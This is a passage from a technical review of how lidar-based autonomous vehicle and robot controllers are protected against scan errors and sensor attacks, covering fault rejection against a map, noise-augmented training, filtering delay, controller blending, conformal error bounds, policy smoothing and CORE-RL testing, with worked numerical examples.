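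### Dropping the part of a scan that conflicts with a map

A filter can detect some failed beams if it can predict the scan. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks*, assume that a vehicle has a map of its surroundings and several ways to estimate its position. For each estimate, their program uses the map to calculate the expected scan and compares it with the measured one. A large mismatch means that either the position estimate or the scan is wrong.

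To find out which, the program divides the scan into sectors, removes one sector at a time from both scans, and repeats the comparison. If the remaining parts agree, it ignores the removed sector and trusts the position. The method mainly targets attacks that fire lasers at a lidar to create false obstacles, and it relies on earlier findings that these attacks normally affect a sector of no more than 8°. It would also work for a mirror or shiny panel that affects a narrow sector, but the sectors would have to be wide enough. A panel 50 cm wide covers about 28° from 1 m away.

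To keep the program from treating ordinary jitter as a fault, Zhang and colleagues assume that the error of each normal lidar point never exceeds a known bound w. Each point contributes at most 1 to a matching score, and a point with an error of w still contributes at least exp(−w²/2s²), where s is the smallest spread of the mapped points around it. The program flags a possible fault only if the total score is lower than such errors could make it.

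This threshold can be too loose to detect a narrow fault. If w equals s, the score of a 100-point scan may fall by 39 before the program reacts. A fault in an 8° sector affects only two of those points and can lower the score by about 2. Detecting it would require w to be about a fifth of s or less. An undetected fault may barely affect the position estimate, since the other 98 points still match the map, but the false points stay in the scan.

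The safety proof then needs a bound on the error of the chosen position estimate, much as the measurement-robust condition does. The proof uses a function B that is at most γ in the safe region, at least 1 in the unsafe region, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of staying safe for T steps is at least 1 − γ − cT. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this lower bound is 98% for 100 steps and falls to zero at 9,900 steps.

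Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone in a city. They shifted the readings from one of its two navigation sensors by 20 m and, in a second scenario, also added a false obstacle to the lidar scan. The method rejected the faulty sensor both times and removed the false obstacle. The drone avoided the buildings, while a simple controller that relied on the faulty sensor did not. Zhang and colleagues show example flights, not a success rate over many runs, and the comparison controller had no way to detect a fault.

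The unsafe region comes from prior knowledge, just as Xiao and colleagues assumed that the other car's position was known. The lidar helps the drone locate itself on the map but does not add obstacles to the barrier function. A pedestrian who is not on the map would look like a false obstacle, and the program might drop that sector of the scan. Zhang and colleagues leave moving obstacles for future work, so the method suits a warehouse or tunnel with fixed walls better than a street.

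## Training, filtering and backup control against scan errors

A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged, but engineers can also make the policy less sensitive to lidar errors. They can add errors to its training scans, clean each scan before the policy receives it, or blend its commands with those of a controller that depends less on the current scan. These changes can prevent crashes, but they can also make the car overcautious or slow to react.

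### Adding errors to the training scans

In a simulator, a program corrupts the exact scan g(x), and the policy chooses its action from the corrupted version. The simulator then moves the car and calculates the reward from the true state. A policy that steers into an opening that exists only in the corrupted scan is penalized for hitting the wall, so over many drives it can learn to rely on several beams instead of one.

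*RangeNav* (2026) uses an unusually complete set of errors. It trains an encoder, a network that compresses a lidar scan for a robot's navigation system. The lidar has several rings of beams, and the corrupted reading of beam j in ring i is

r̃ᵢⱼ = clip(rᵢⱼ + bᵢ + ηᵢⱼ, d_min, d_max)

All beams in a ring share the bias bᵢ. The jitter ηᵢⱼ grows with distance and near edges, where neighbouring readings differ sharply. The program then deletes random readings and whole blocks of neighbours, and fills the gaps with the maximum distance. The encoder learns to reconstruct the clean scan from this input. Deleting whole blocks is important because independent deletions almost never produce a hole like the one a shiny panel leaves.

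Many policies are trained with much simpler errors. Trumpp and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the scan, speed and rate of turn, but do not mention missing returns. Their training takes less than 15 minutes on one workstation, so computing time is not the main difficulty in training with noise.

The range of simulated errors should be based on measurements of the real sensor. For a scanner with 3 cm of jitter, an engineer might draw σ from 0 to 6 cm and the bias from −5 to 5 cm at the start of each simulated drive. Drawing a new bias for every scan would turn it into jitter, which the policy could average away. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly fits its simulator to a small car's mechanics before randomising the simulation. It assumes that the vehicle's state is known perfectly, so it does not cover lidar noise.

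The range of noise can also widen during training. *INTACT* (2025), which trains networks to interpret lidar data rather than to steer, starts with lightly corrupted scans and gradually adds more complex noise. Maghsoumi and Fallah point out that such a schedule gives no guarantee about errors it leaves out.

### Why too much noise makes a policy timid

Suppose passing a parked van earns a reward of 10, hitting it costs 100 and waiting earns nothing. Passing is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 9%. If the car measures 20 cm to spare and σ is 5 cm, that chance is about 0.003%. If σ is 20 cm, it is 16%, so the best policy waits. (Both figures assume a single reading and no other information about the gap.)

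A policy trained at σ = 20 cm may also wait when its lidar is accurate, because it has learned that a reading of 20 cm is unreliable. Maghsoumi and Fallah warn that excessive randomisation can produce such conservative policies, which perform poorly in races.

Noise can also stop a policy from learning. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), a simulated agent navigated using 64 lidar readings, with Gaussian noise in both training and testing. Two of the three learning methods improved slightly under mild noise but failed as the noise increased. The third, which also learns from failed attempts, declined more gradually, but it improved only marginally at a noise level of 7.5%.

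Slower driving under noise can be acceptable. The racing policy in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) slowed down as observation noise increased, but completed its laps and did not lose stability more often. The researchers attribute this to more cautious driving. In the 2024 navigation benchmark, by contrast, training with noise led policies to take more risks.

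### Policies trained with and without errors

The most informative experiment would train the same policy on lidar scans with and without noise, then test both versions on clean scans, noisy scans and a real car. No driving or racing study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done all of this.

Trumpp and colleagues tested a noise-trained policy on a real car. It took 30.5 seconds to drive five laps of a track it had never trained on, 2.0 seconds longer than in simulation. They did not train a version without noise, so the test doesn't show whether the noise helped. A hand-written follow-the-gap controller, which involves no training, was also slower on the real car, by 2.1 seconds. Differences in tyres and motors between the simulation and the real car could explain much of both slowdowns.

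Two studies of other vehicles do include a version without disturbances. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) removed all randomisation and noise from one policy's training and simulated testing. That policy survived 95% of runs on one level of the simulated trail, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with randomisation. On the real robot, policies trained without randomisation shook violently and fell immediately.

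*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) found the same pattern with a car that drifts around figure-of-eight paths. Removing random disturbances to the car's motion from training raised simulated success from 75% to 80%, although with 100 trials per version, that difference could be due to chance. Only the version trained with every kind of randomisation worked on the real car. In both studies, choosing a policy by its simulated score would have meant choosing one that failed in reality. Neither study isolates the effect of sensor noise, because the bicycle study removed everything at once and the drifting study varied the disturbances to the car's motion.

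*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tests a simulated robot with its lidar on and off, using the same 500 seeds for every policy. Two of the networks were trained with camera and lidar data randomly dropped, and two were trained without this. But the two pairs also have different architectures, so a difference in their results would not show what the training contributed.

The evidence that training helps against new kinds of error is weak. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained a camera-based steering network with one corrupted copy of each training image. On the road, the retrained network handled real rain, glare and dirt better, and drove as well as before in normal conditions. Artificial errors can help against real ones, but the artificial set already included rain, raindrops and glare, and each condition had only three runs. The researchers could not retrain the car's lidar system in the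 same way because it groups points with a geometric rule instead of a trained network.

Earlier robot experiments were less encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that training with random errors gave a simulated car almost no protection against errors chosen to cause harm. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that was robust to missing lidar returns, even though they included those errors in training. Noisy training is also not always necessary for steadier driving. The SRPL policies of Keswani and Bhattacharyya kept costs low under noise, although they apparently learned from clean scans.

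### Filtering the scan and the delay it adds

A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value among its neighbours. With five beams, it removes up to two bad readings. If each beam fails independently in 2% of scans, three or more of the five fail about once in 13,000 scans. The filter uses only the current scan, so it adds almost no delay.

A five-beam median filter can't correct the readings when a shiny panel covers all five beams, and it can also remove a real obstacle. With beams 0.25° apart, a pole 8 cm wide at 10 m covers only one or two beams, so the filter deletes it. With beams 3° apart, the filter could also delete a person 5 m away.

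Averaging neighbouring beams reduces jitter, but a few large errors can still shift the average. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* uses an averaging filter to produce its ten distances. If each distance is the mean of 108 beams hitting a wall 1 m away, independent jitter falls by a factor of about ten. But if five of those beams get no return and read 10 m, the mean rises by 42 cm, while the median would hardly change.

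*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (2024) uses a small network to check each scan for noise and applies a bilateral filter only to the scans that the network flags. The filter averages neighbouring readings but gives little weight to those at very different distances, which keeps the edges of objects sharp. The same weighting would leave a lone missing return almost unchanged, because that reading differs from its neighbours by metres.

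Averaging over time makes the data older. If scans arrive every T seconds, the average of the last n has a mean age of

(n − 1)T/2

Five scans at 10 Hz are 0 to 0.4 seconds old, or 0.2 seconds on average. A car approaching a wall at 10 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so the averaged distance is 2 m too long. The table gives the error for several filters, with independent jitter of 3 cm per scan.

| Filter | Mean age of data | Distance error at 10 m/s | Remaining jitter |
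|---|---|---|---|
| Latest scan only | 0 s | 0 m | 3.0 cm |
| 2 scans at 10 Hz | 0.05 s | 0.5 m | 2.1 cm |
| 5 scans at 10 Hz | 0.2 s | 2 m | 1.3 cm |
| 5 scans at 40 Hz | 0.05 s | 0.5 m | 1.3 cm |

The five-scan average at 10 Hz removes less than 2 cm of jitter and adds 2 m of error. Even averaging two scans reduces the total error only if the closing speed is below √2·σ/T, which is 0.42 m/s at 10 Hz. Averaging may therefore suit parking, but not driving on a road. A median over time has a similar delay. When the distance changes steadily, the median of five scans is the middle one, which is 0.2 seconds old.

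Software can reduce the delay from averaging scans by first shifting the older ones to account for the car's own motion. This works for walls if the motion estimate is good, but a braking car ahead would still appear where it used to be.

A network with memory can learn how much weight to give each scan. It may receive several scans at once, like the racing policy of Trumpp and colleagues, or carry an internal summary from one scan to the next. Because it doesn't have to average the scans, it can react quickly to a sudden change. But if the training scans are exact, the latest distances are always the best ones, and training doesn't reward filtering them. Memory therefore works best when the training scans include noise.

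Running the network adds to any filtering delay. Trumpp and colleagues measured an average of 3.5 milliseconds on their small car for preparing the scan, running the network and sending the command. At 5 m/s, the car travels less than 2 cm in that time.

### Blending the policy with another controller

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If one controller steers 10° left to avoid a parked car and another steers 10° right, the average of the two commands is to go straight, which would hit the parked car.

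Racing simulations by Trumpp and colleagues show that combining a learned policy with a line-following controller can lead to more collisions than using either alone. The controller, which follows a stored racing line using the car's position on a map, had no collisions on six test tracks. A learned policy alone had 0.07 collisions per lap, and a policy trained to add corrections to the controller had 0.22, almost all on one track. In their own method, the controller guides early training and then fades out completely, and the resulting policy had no collisions.

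Elgouhary and El-Wakeel instead train a network to choose the blend 30 times a second:

u = (1 − w)·u_line + w·u_gap

Here u_line comes from a line-following controller and u_gap from a follow-the-gap controller. The network sets w between 0 and 1. When no other car is close ahead, w is 0 and the line-following controller drives alone. A monitor stops the car if the clearance ahead is too small or the data are too old. The monitor has no independent distance sensor, so a false short reading could stop the car needlessly and a missing return could prevent a necessary stop.

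The network trained on a simulated track called Levine, without added lidar errors, and then had to overtake a slower car on another track, IMS. The predictive baseline it was compared with simulates 9 or 17 steering angles for 0.8 seconds each and rejects or penalises paths that the scan shows as blocked.

With clean scans, the blending controller succeeded in all ten heats, while the baseline succeeded in nine and ran out of time in the other. Neither controller collided or left the track. A difference of one heat in ten is weak evidence that the blending controller is better. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel give no unsafe-proximity rates for these runs.

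With jitter, delay and repeated scans added, the blending controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the baseline's as false 10 cm readings became more frequent. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel plot these results but do not give the percentages in the text. The rates are also quite uncertain because each setting had only 30 heats. For example, success in 24 of 30 heats would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 61% to 92%.

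The blending network was not trained with these errors, so the result is some evidence that a backup controller can help against unfamiliar errors. But the baseline may have received less information. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel describe the two controllers' inputs as the same, yet their list of software connections gives the other car's position to the blending network and not to the baseline. They also evaluated a version without that position, but do not say which version produced the curves. They did not test the line-following and gap-following controllers separately, so the benefit of blending them is unclear.

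A line-following controller is also a less independent backup on a real car than in the simulator, where it receives the car's exact position. Many real cars estimate their position by matching lidar scans to a map, so the same faulty scan could cause errors in both the line-following controller and the learned one. Estimating position from wheel sensors would avoid this, but the error grows as the car drives.

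A car that switches to a backup also needs a signal that something is wrong. When Tampuu and colleagues tested steering networks on a real car, most interventions by the safety driver followed a period of shaking steering. On recorded drives, a measure of how much successive commands differed correlated at −0.72 with the distance driven per intervention, almost as strong as the −0.76 for average steering error. Smoothing the commands would hide this warning. If scan errors kept showing an opening that wasn't there, the warning might never appear, because the policy could steer smoothly towards the opening.

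### Why a changed controller needs a new proof

A proof for π(g(x)) covers one network with specific weights. Training with noise changes those weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even when the scans are exact. Waite and colleagues therefore made a new proof after adding their learned denoiser.

Averaging scans over time also changes how the car drives when the scans are clean. In the hallway that Ivanov and colleagues modelled, a car that starts its tightest turn 0.3 seconds late can hit the far wall. Averaging seven scans at ten per second makes the data 0.3 seconds old on average, so the filter could cause a crash that the original proof had ruled out. A new proof would also have to track the stored scans along with the car's current state, because the next command depends on both.

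Blending requires a proof that covers the combined command for every value of w the network could choose. Fewer crashes in tests can't replace that proof, because they are evidence only about the errors and traffic in those tests. Trumpp and colleagues call their policy "non-verifiable", although it had no collisions on the six test tracks.

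## Safety bounds that include the noise

The measurement-robust barrier condition needs a bound ε on the error in the estimated state. Conformal prediction calculates such a bound from recorded errors and limits how often the actual error exceeds it. Policy smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every scan error up to a certain total size. CORE-RL, the test procedure of GS and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the failure rate under one chosen kind of noise.

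### A bound from recorded errors

Suppose an engineer records 99 scans at known positions and measures the error in a network's position estimate for each one. For 95% coverage, the bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 95 and staying within the bound.

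For k recorded errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the r-th smallest error, where

r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With fewer than 19 errors and α = 5%, r is larger than k, so there is no finite bound.

The calculation doesn't require a formula for the noise, so it works for skewed errors and for errors that jump by metres. But it doesn't limit the size of errors beyond the bound. If missing returns spoil 2% of the position estimates, a 95% bound can be a few centimetres while errors beyond it reach several metres. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of recordings, and about one in 40 sets of 99 recordings gives a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors.

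*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses such a bound to steer a small simulated racing car down a hallway. A network estimates the car's position and heading from 64 lidar beams, and a measurement-robust barrier function keeps the car away from the walls. Each beam overestimates distance by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with parameter 2/3. The average error is 1.5 m, as much as the hallway's width, if that parameter is the rate, or 0.67 m if it is the scale. Both are far larger than the jitter of a real scanner.

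The calculation starts with a grid of positions and headings. At each grid point x_j, a simulator supplies many noisy scans, and the formula above gives an error bound E_j. For states between the grid points, the bound is

max E_j + (L_p·L_q + 1)s

Here s is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, L_p limits how fast the scan changes with the state, and L_q limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the scan. In any single state, the estimate is guaranteed to be within this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

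Yang and colleagues chose α = 25% and obtained a bound of 0.34, which combines metres of position with radians of heading. They used 0.35 in the barrier condition, which keeps the estimated position about 35 cm from each wall and leaves a strip 80 cm wide. In 100 simulated drives of 30 seconds each, 93% were safe, compared with 16% for an ordinary barrier function that made no allowance for error in the network's estimate.

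The term with L_p assumes that the scan changes smoothly as the car moves. But a beam's distance reading jumps when the beam slips past the inside corner of a hallway and hits a farther wall, or when it moves onto a shiny panel. Yang and colleagues also estimated the two limits from samples, which may have missed the steepest changes.

### From one reading to a whole drive

If each estimate has a 95% chance of being within the bound and the errors are independent, the chance that 70 estimates in a row are all within it is only 2.8%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of per-estimate guarantee to guide aircraft on taxiways. For each observation, the program computes a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and a shield uses that set to restrict the available actions. The probability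 applies to each observation separately, so the chance that at least one set misses the true state grows with the length of the trip.

Yang and colleagues guarantee safety for a whole drive with probability (1 − α)^m, where m is the number of times the controller updates its command. The controller must update before the car has moved far enough to use up the difference between 0.34 and 0.35. At the car's top speed of 1.4 m/s, that takes about 7 milliseconds, so a 30-second drive has over 4,000 updates. With α = 25%, the guaranteed probability is 5.6% after ten updates and practically zero after 30 seconds. The 93% is therefore a test result, far above the guaranteed probability. To guarantee 95% for the whole drive, α would have to be about 0.0012%, which would take about 83,000 scans at every grid point, while the entire calibration set had 12,500.

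Another approach divides α, the allowed probability of failure, among the T steps of the drive. The errors don't have to be independent, because the chance that the bound fails at one or more steps is never more than the sum of the chances for each step. For the bounds to hold at all 70 steps of a drive with 95% probability, each may fail with a probability of about 0.07%. That requires at least 1,399 recorded drives, and with exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

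Giving each drive one score, its largest error, is more efficient. With 99 recorded drives, the 95th smallest score is an error bound that holds throughout a new drive with 95% probability. The errors within a drive may depend on each other in any way, so the bound still holds when a bias lasts the whole drive. However, a single bad spot, such as a glass door, can raise the bound along the entire route.

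*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate bound for each region of the state space. A drive's score in a region is its largest error there, and the allowed failure probability α is split equally among the M regions. With seven regions and 1,500 drives, the bound in each region is the tenth-largest score, whereas a single region would allow the 75th-largest. Adding regions therefore helps only if errors differ enough between regions to offset the stricter rank. A search program places the boundaries. It gives extra weight to regions the car visits often and to the first steps of a drive, because early errors grow during the proof.

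Verisig then treats each regional bound as a worst-case error and computes every state the car could reach. The result guarantees that at least 95% of drives stay inside the computed sets. This is weaker than the hallway proof of Ivanov and colleagues, which covered every starting position. If the car is unsafe from 4% of starting positions, the 95% guarantee can still hold, but it doesn't protect a car that always starts from one of those positions.

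Waite and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill and locates itself with a camera. With seven regions, the widest computed set measured 0.115, compared with 0.225 for bounds that varied with time instead of position, but the calculation took five times as long. The placement of the regions mattered a lot. Five regions of equal size gave 0.520, which was worse than the time-based bounds.

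Geng and colleagues also let the permitted failure probability differ between regions, which usually made the sets slightly smaller. Across all their versions of the hill test, between 94.2% and 96.1% of 2,000 new drives stayed within the error bounds, close to the intended 95%. The network was trained on images with different contrast, while both the calibration and the test images were blurred. Conformal prediction can therefore cover noise that was absent from a network's training data, as long as the calibration data include it.

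These methods all need an estimate of the state, which a policy that steers directly from the scan does not produce. An engineer could instead record how much the steering command for the noisy scan differs from the command for the exact scan, |π(g(x) + e) − π(g(x))|, and take a high quantile of these differences. A proof would then let the steering angle vary by that amount around the command for the exact scan. Recording the differences would require an accurate map and the car's true position, and the proof would still have to model every beam of the exact scan.

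### When the policy visits new states

A conformal bound can fail when the policy changes, even if the lidar and the building stay the same. Suppose the calibration drives stay in the middle of a hallway, where estimates are off by at most 10 cm. A new policy cuts the corner and passes close to a shiny door, where estimates are off by a metre. The calibration data contain no errors that large, so the 95% guarantee does not apply to the new drives.

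Waite and colleagues therefore assume that the calibration drives use the same controller as the final car, and they leave other cases to future work. A safety filter can break this assumption. An engineer records errors and uses them to calculate a bound for the filter, but the filter then changes where the car drives, so the recorded errors may no longer match the ones that occur. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating at every grid point, whether or not the car usually goes there, but this requires many more scans and the smoothness assumption. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, designed a calibration method for object detectors whose guarantee is meant to hold when the visited states change in this way.

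A change in the surroundings is easier to allow for if its frequency has a known limit. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends *robust* conformal prediction, which uses a stricter quantile, for the gap between simulation and reality. In a simple case, a new kind of error affects at most 3% of drives and the rest are unchanged, so the probability of any outcome can change by at most 3 percentage points. With 99 recorded drives, taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th gives 98% coverage before the change and at least 95% after it. If the new error affects every drive, no quantile of the old recordings gives a guarantee.

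### Adding noise on purpose

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) introduces policy smoothing. At every step, software adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation before the policy receives it, both in testing and on the finished car. The added noise limits how much any other scan error can change the outcome, because a small shift is hard to distinguish from the noise.

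Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy completes a drive safely when the sensor itself is exact. Let B be the total size of the sensor errors, the square root of the sum of their squares over all beams and all scans in the drive. Then the probability of a safe drive is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, so Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(2.33) = 99%. For p = 99%, the formula gives:

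| Total error B | Guaranteed probability of a safe drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5σ | 97% |
| σ | 91% |
| 2σ | 63% |
| 3σ | 25% |

The proof is difficult because an attacker can choose each error after seeing how the drive has gone so far. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case, and that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the task. In practice p is unknown, so an engineer has to replace it with a lower confidence bound computed from many simulated drives.

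The same approach gives a lower bound on average reward, by combining the bounds on the probability of exceeding many reward levels. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a bound on average reward directly, by solving an optimisation problem. But the experiments of Liu and colleagues showed that a bound on reward can fail to reflect danger, so for a safety guarantee p should be the probability of a drive without a collision.

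Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as total reward. Their action certificates apply to policies that score each available action and choose the best. After averaging the scores over the added noise and rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, the choice cannot change if the error in the current scan is smaller than

(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(best score) − Φ⁻¹(second-best score)]

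With scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.5 m, the limit is 15 cm for all beams together. Wu and colleagues tested CROP on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a highway-driving task. A policy that can output any steering angle in a range would have to be restricted to a fixed list of angles before this certificate could apply.

Lidar errors use up the permitted total quickly. Suppose σ = 0.5 m, far more than a real scanner's jitter. A single missing return that reads 7 m too long is an error of 14σ, which reduces the guaranteed probability to practically zero. If a shiny panel makes five beams read 4 m too long in 20 consecutive scans, the total is 4 × √100 = 40 m, or 80σ. To keep the guaranteed probability above 50% in that case, σ would have to be more than 17 m, and no policy could drive with that much noise on every beam.

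Small errors add up across beams and scans. A bias of 3 cm on 64 beams over 100 scans has a total size of 0.03 × √6,400 = 2.4 m. With σ = 0.5 m, this lowers the guaranteed probability from 99% to less than 1%, even though the car would probably drive almost as before. The guarantee falls this far because the formula has to cover the worst error of that total size, such as one beam that reads 2.4 m too long at the worst moment. Policy smoothing therefore suits short drives and sensors with few inputs better than long drives with a full scan.

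### Ten thousand runs at each noise level

In their October 2026 CORE-RL paper, GS and colleagues tested four policies on each of three simulated robots. A point robot and a small car have to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a four-legged "ant" has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Two of the policies were trained with the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO. The other two were trained with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which also aim to keep the average cost of unsafe events below 25.

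The point and car robots have inputs called lidar that differ a lot from a real scan. According to the *Goal* page of the Safety-Gymnasium simulator's documentation, the robot receives 16 values for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases, each between 0 and 1 with a maximum distance of 3. The *Objects* page explains that the usual "pseudo lidar" calculates the values for each type of object from the objects' positions. Because each type has separate values, the input identifies the type of object detected, and a vase never hides a hazard. A real lidar measures the distance to the nearest surface and doesn't identify it.

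If the simulator's unit is a metre, noise of 0.05 on these values equals 15 cm and noise of 0.10 equals 30 cm. In the example on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, the point robot also receives 12 readings from an accelerometer, a speed sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. These readings are unbounded, so it is unclear how GS and colleagues scaled the noise.

For each kind of noise, every policy ran 10,000 episodes under each of nine combinations of observation and action noise. An episode fails if the task is unfinished or the cost exceeds 100. A combination passes if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate, corrected for the nine tests, is at most 5%. The table shows the results for TRPO-Lagrangian on the point robot, without action noise.

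| Observation noise | Failed episodes | Upper bound | Episodes over the cost limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% | Pass |
| Gaussian, 0.05 | 38.9% | 40.0% | 11.2% | Fail |
| Gaussian, 0.10 | 67.4% | 68.5% | 15.2% | Fail |
| Uniform, 0.05 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 8.2% | Fail |
| Uniform, 0.10 | 48.3% | 49.5% | 13.1% | Fail |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% | Pass |
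| Adversarial, 0.06 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% | Pass |

Gaussian noise of 0.05 raised the average cost by only 9%, from 29.3 to 31.8, but the share of episodes over the cost limit rose fivefold, so a plot of average cost would have missed most of the change.

TRPO-Lagrangian was the only policy that passed in any setting. The next table shows how many of its nine settings passed for each robot and kind of noise.

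| Robot | Gaussian | Uniform | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ant | 1 | 2 | 7 |

All three robots failed in every setting with Gaussian or uniform observation noise, so the passes in those two columns are for exact observations. The ant failed about 92% of episodes at the lower level of Gaussian observation noise but never exceeded the cost limit, because it hardly ran.

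The car failed the test without any noise, with an upper bound of 5.1%, and passed with Gaussian noise on its actions, with a bound of 4.9%. Both bounds are so close to the threshold that passing or failing means little. Action noise probably didn't make the car safer, since the underlying counts were 460 and 444 failures in 10,000 episodes, a difference that chance easily explains.

It is hard to believe that the adversarial results show the worst case. An attacker who can change each input by up to 6% of its range could copy any uniform error of up to 5%, so the attack should do at least as much damage. Yet the point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes under the attack and 25.2% under uniform noise. Either the attack was weak, or the two kinds of noise had different scales. The second is plausible because GS and colleagues say they scaled the random noise by each input's range but do not mention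 scaling the attack. If they assumed a very wide range for the accelerometer, for example, random noise on that sensor could have caused many of the failures. In that case, we could learn little from the results about the effect of errors in the distances.

The passes also depend on a generous cost limit of 100, four times the limit of 25 used to train the policy. At a limit of 25, the point robot's upper bound under adversarial noise averages 47.5% over the nine settings, so it would clearly fail.

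GS and colleagues describe the settings that pass as a region in which the policy is safe to use, but the bounds apply only to the noise levels they tested. The results don't show where between 0 and 0.05 the point robot starts to fail. A jitter of 3 cm, typical of a real lidar, corresponds to 0.01 on this scale, which is in that range.

### If the real noise differs from the assumed noise

The table compares the promises for a whole drive.

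| Method | Assumption about the noise | Promise | If the real errors are different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal bound, one score per drive | New drives have the same error distribution as the recorded ones | At least 95% of drives stay within the error bound | Coverage falls by at most the share of drives affected |
| Policy smoothing | The total error is at most B | A minimum probability of a safe drive, for every error pattern up to B | The promise weakens as the total grows and soon becomes useless |
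| CORE-RL | The noise has the tested distribution and level | At most 5% of episodes fail | The failure rate rises by at most the share of episodes affected |

Suppose a car passes its tests in a building without shiny doors, and then a door that returns no light appears on 2% of its routes. A conformal guarantee of 95% drops to 93%, and a CORE-RL upper bound of 3.3% rises to 5.3%, just over the threshold. If the door is on every route, neither method gives any guarantee until someone collects new data. The smoothing guarantee still formally applies, but if the door affects five beams for half a second, the guaranteed probability on those routes is practically zero.

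Policy smoothing is more useful when errors are small but their pattern is unknown. It covers an error that always pushes the car towards the same wall, without a separate test, if the error's total size is below B. Conformal prediction and CORE-RL would need data in which that error occurs, and a random noise generator may never produce such an error.

All three also assume that the rest of the test matches reality. If p comes from a simulator whose tyres grip better than real ones, the smoothing formula starts from the wrong probability, however small the lidar errors are. Conformal prediction combined with reachability also needs a correct model of the car's motion, although its error measurements can come from the real sensor. If the lidar or building changes, a new 95% bound for whole drives requires at least 19 recorded drives with known true positions. With only 19, the bound is the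 largest error in any of them, so one bad reading could make it too wide to use.
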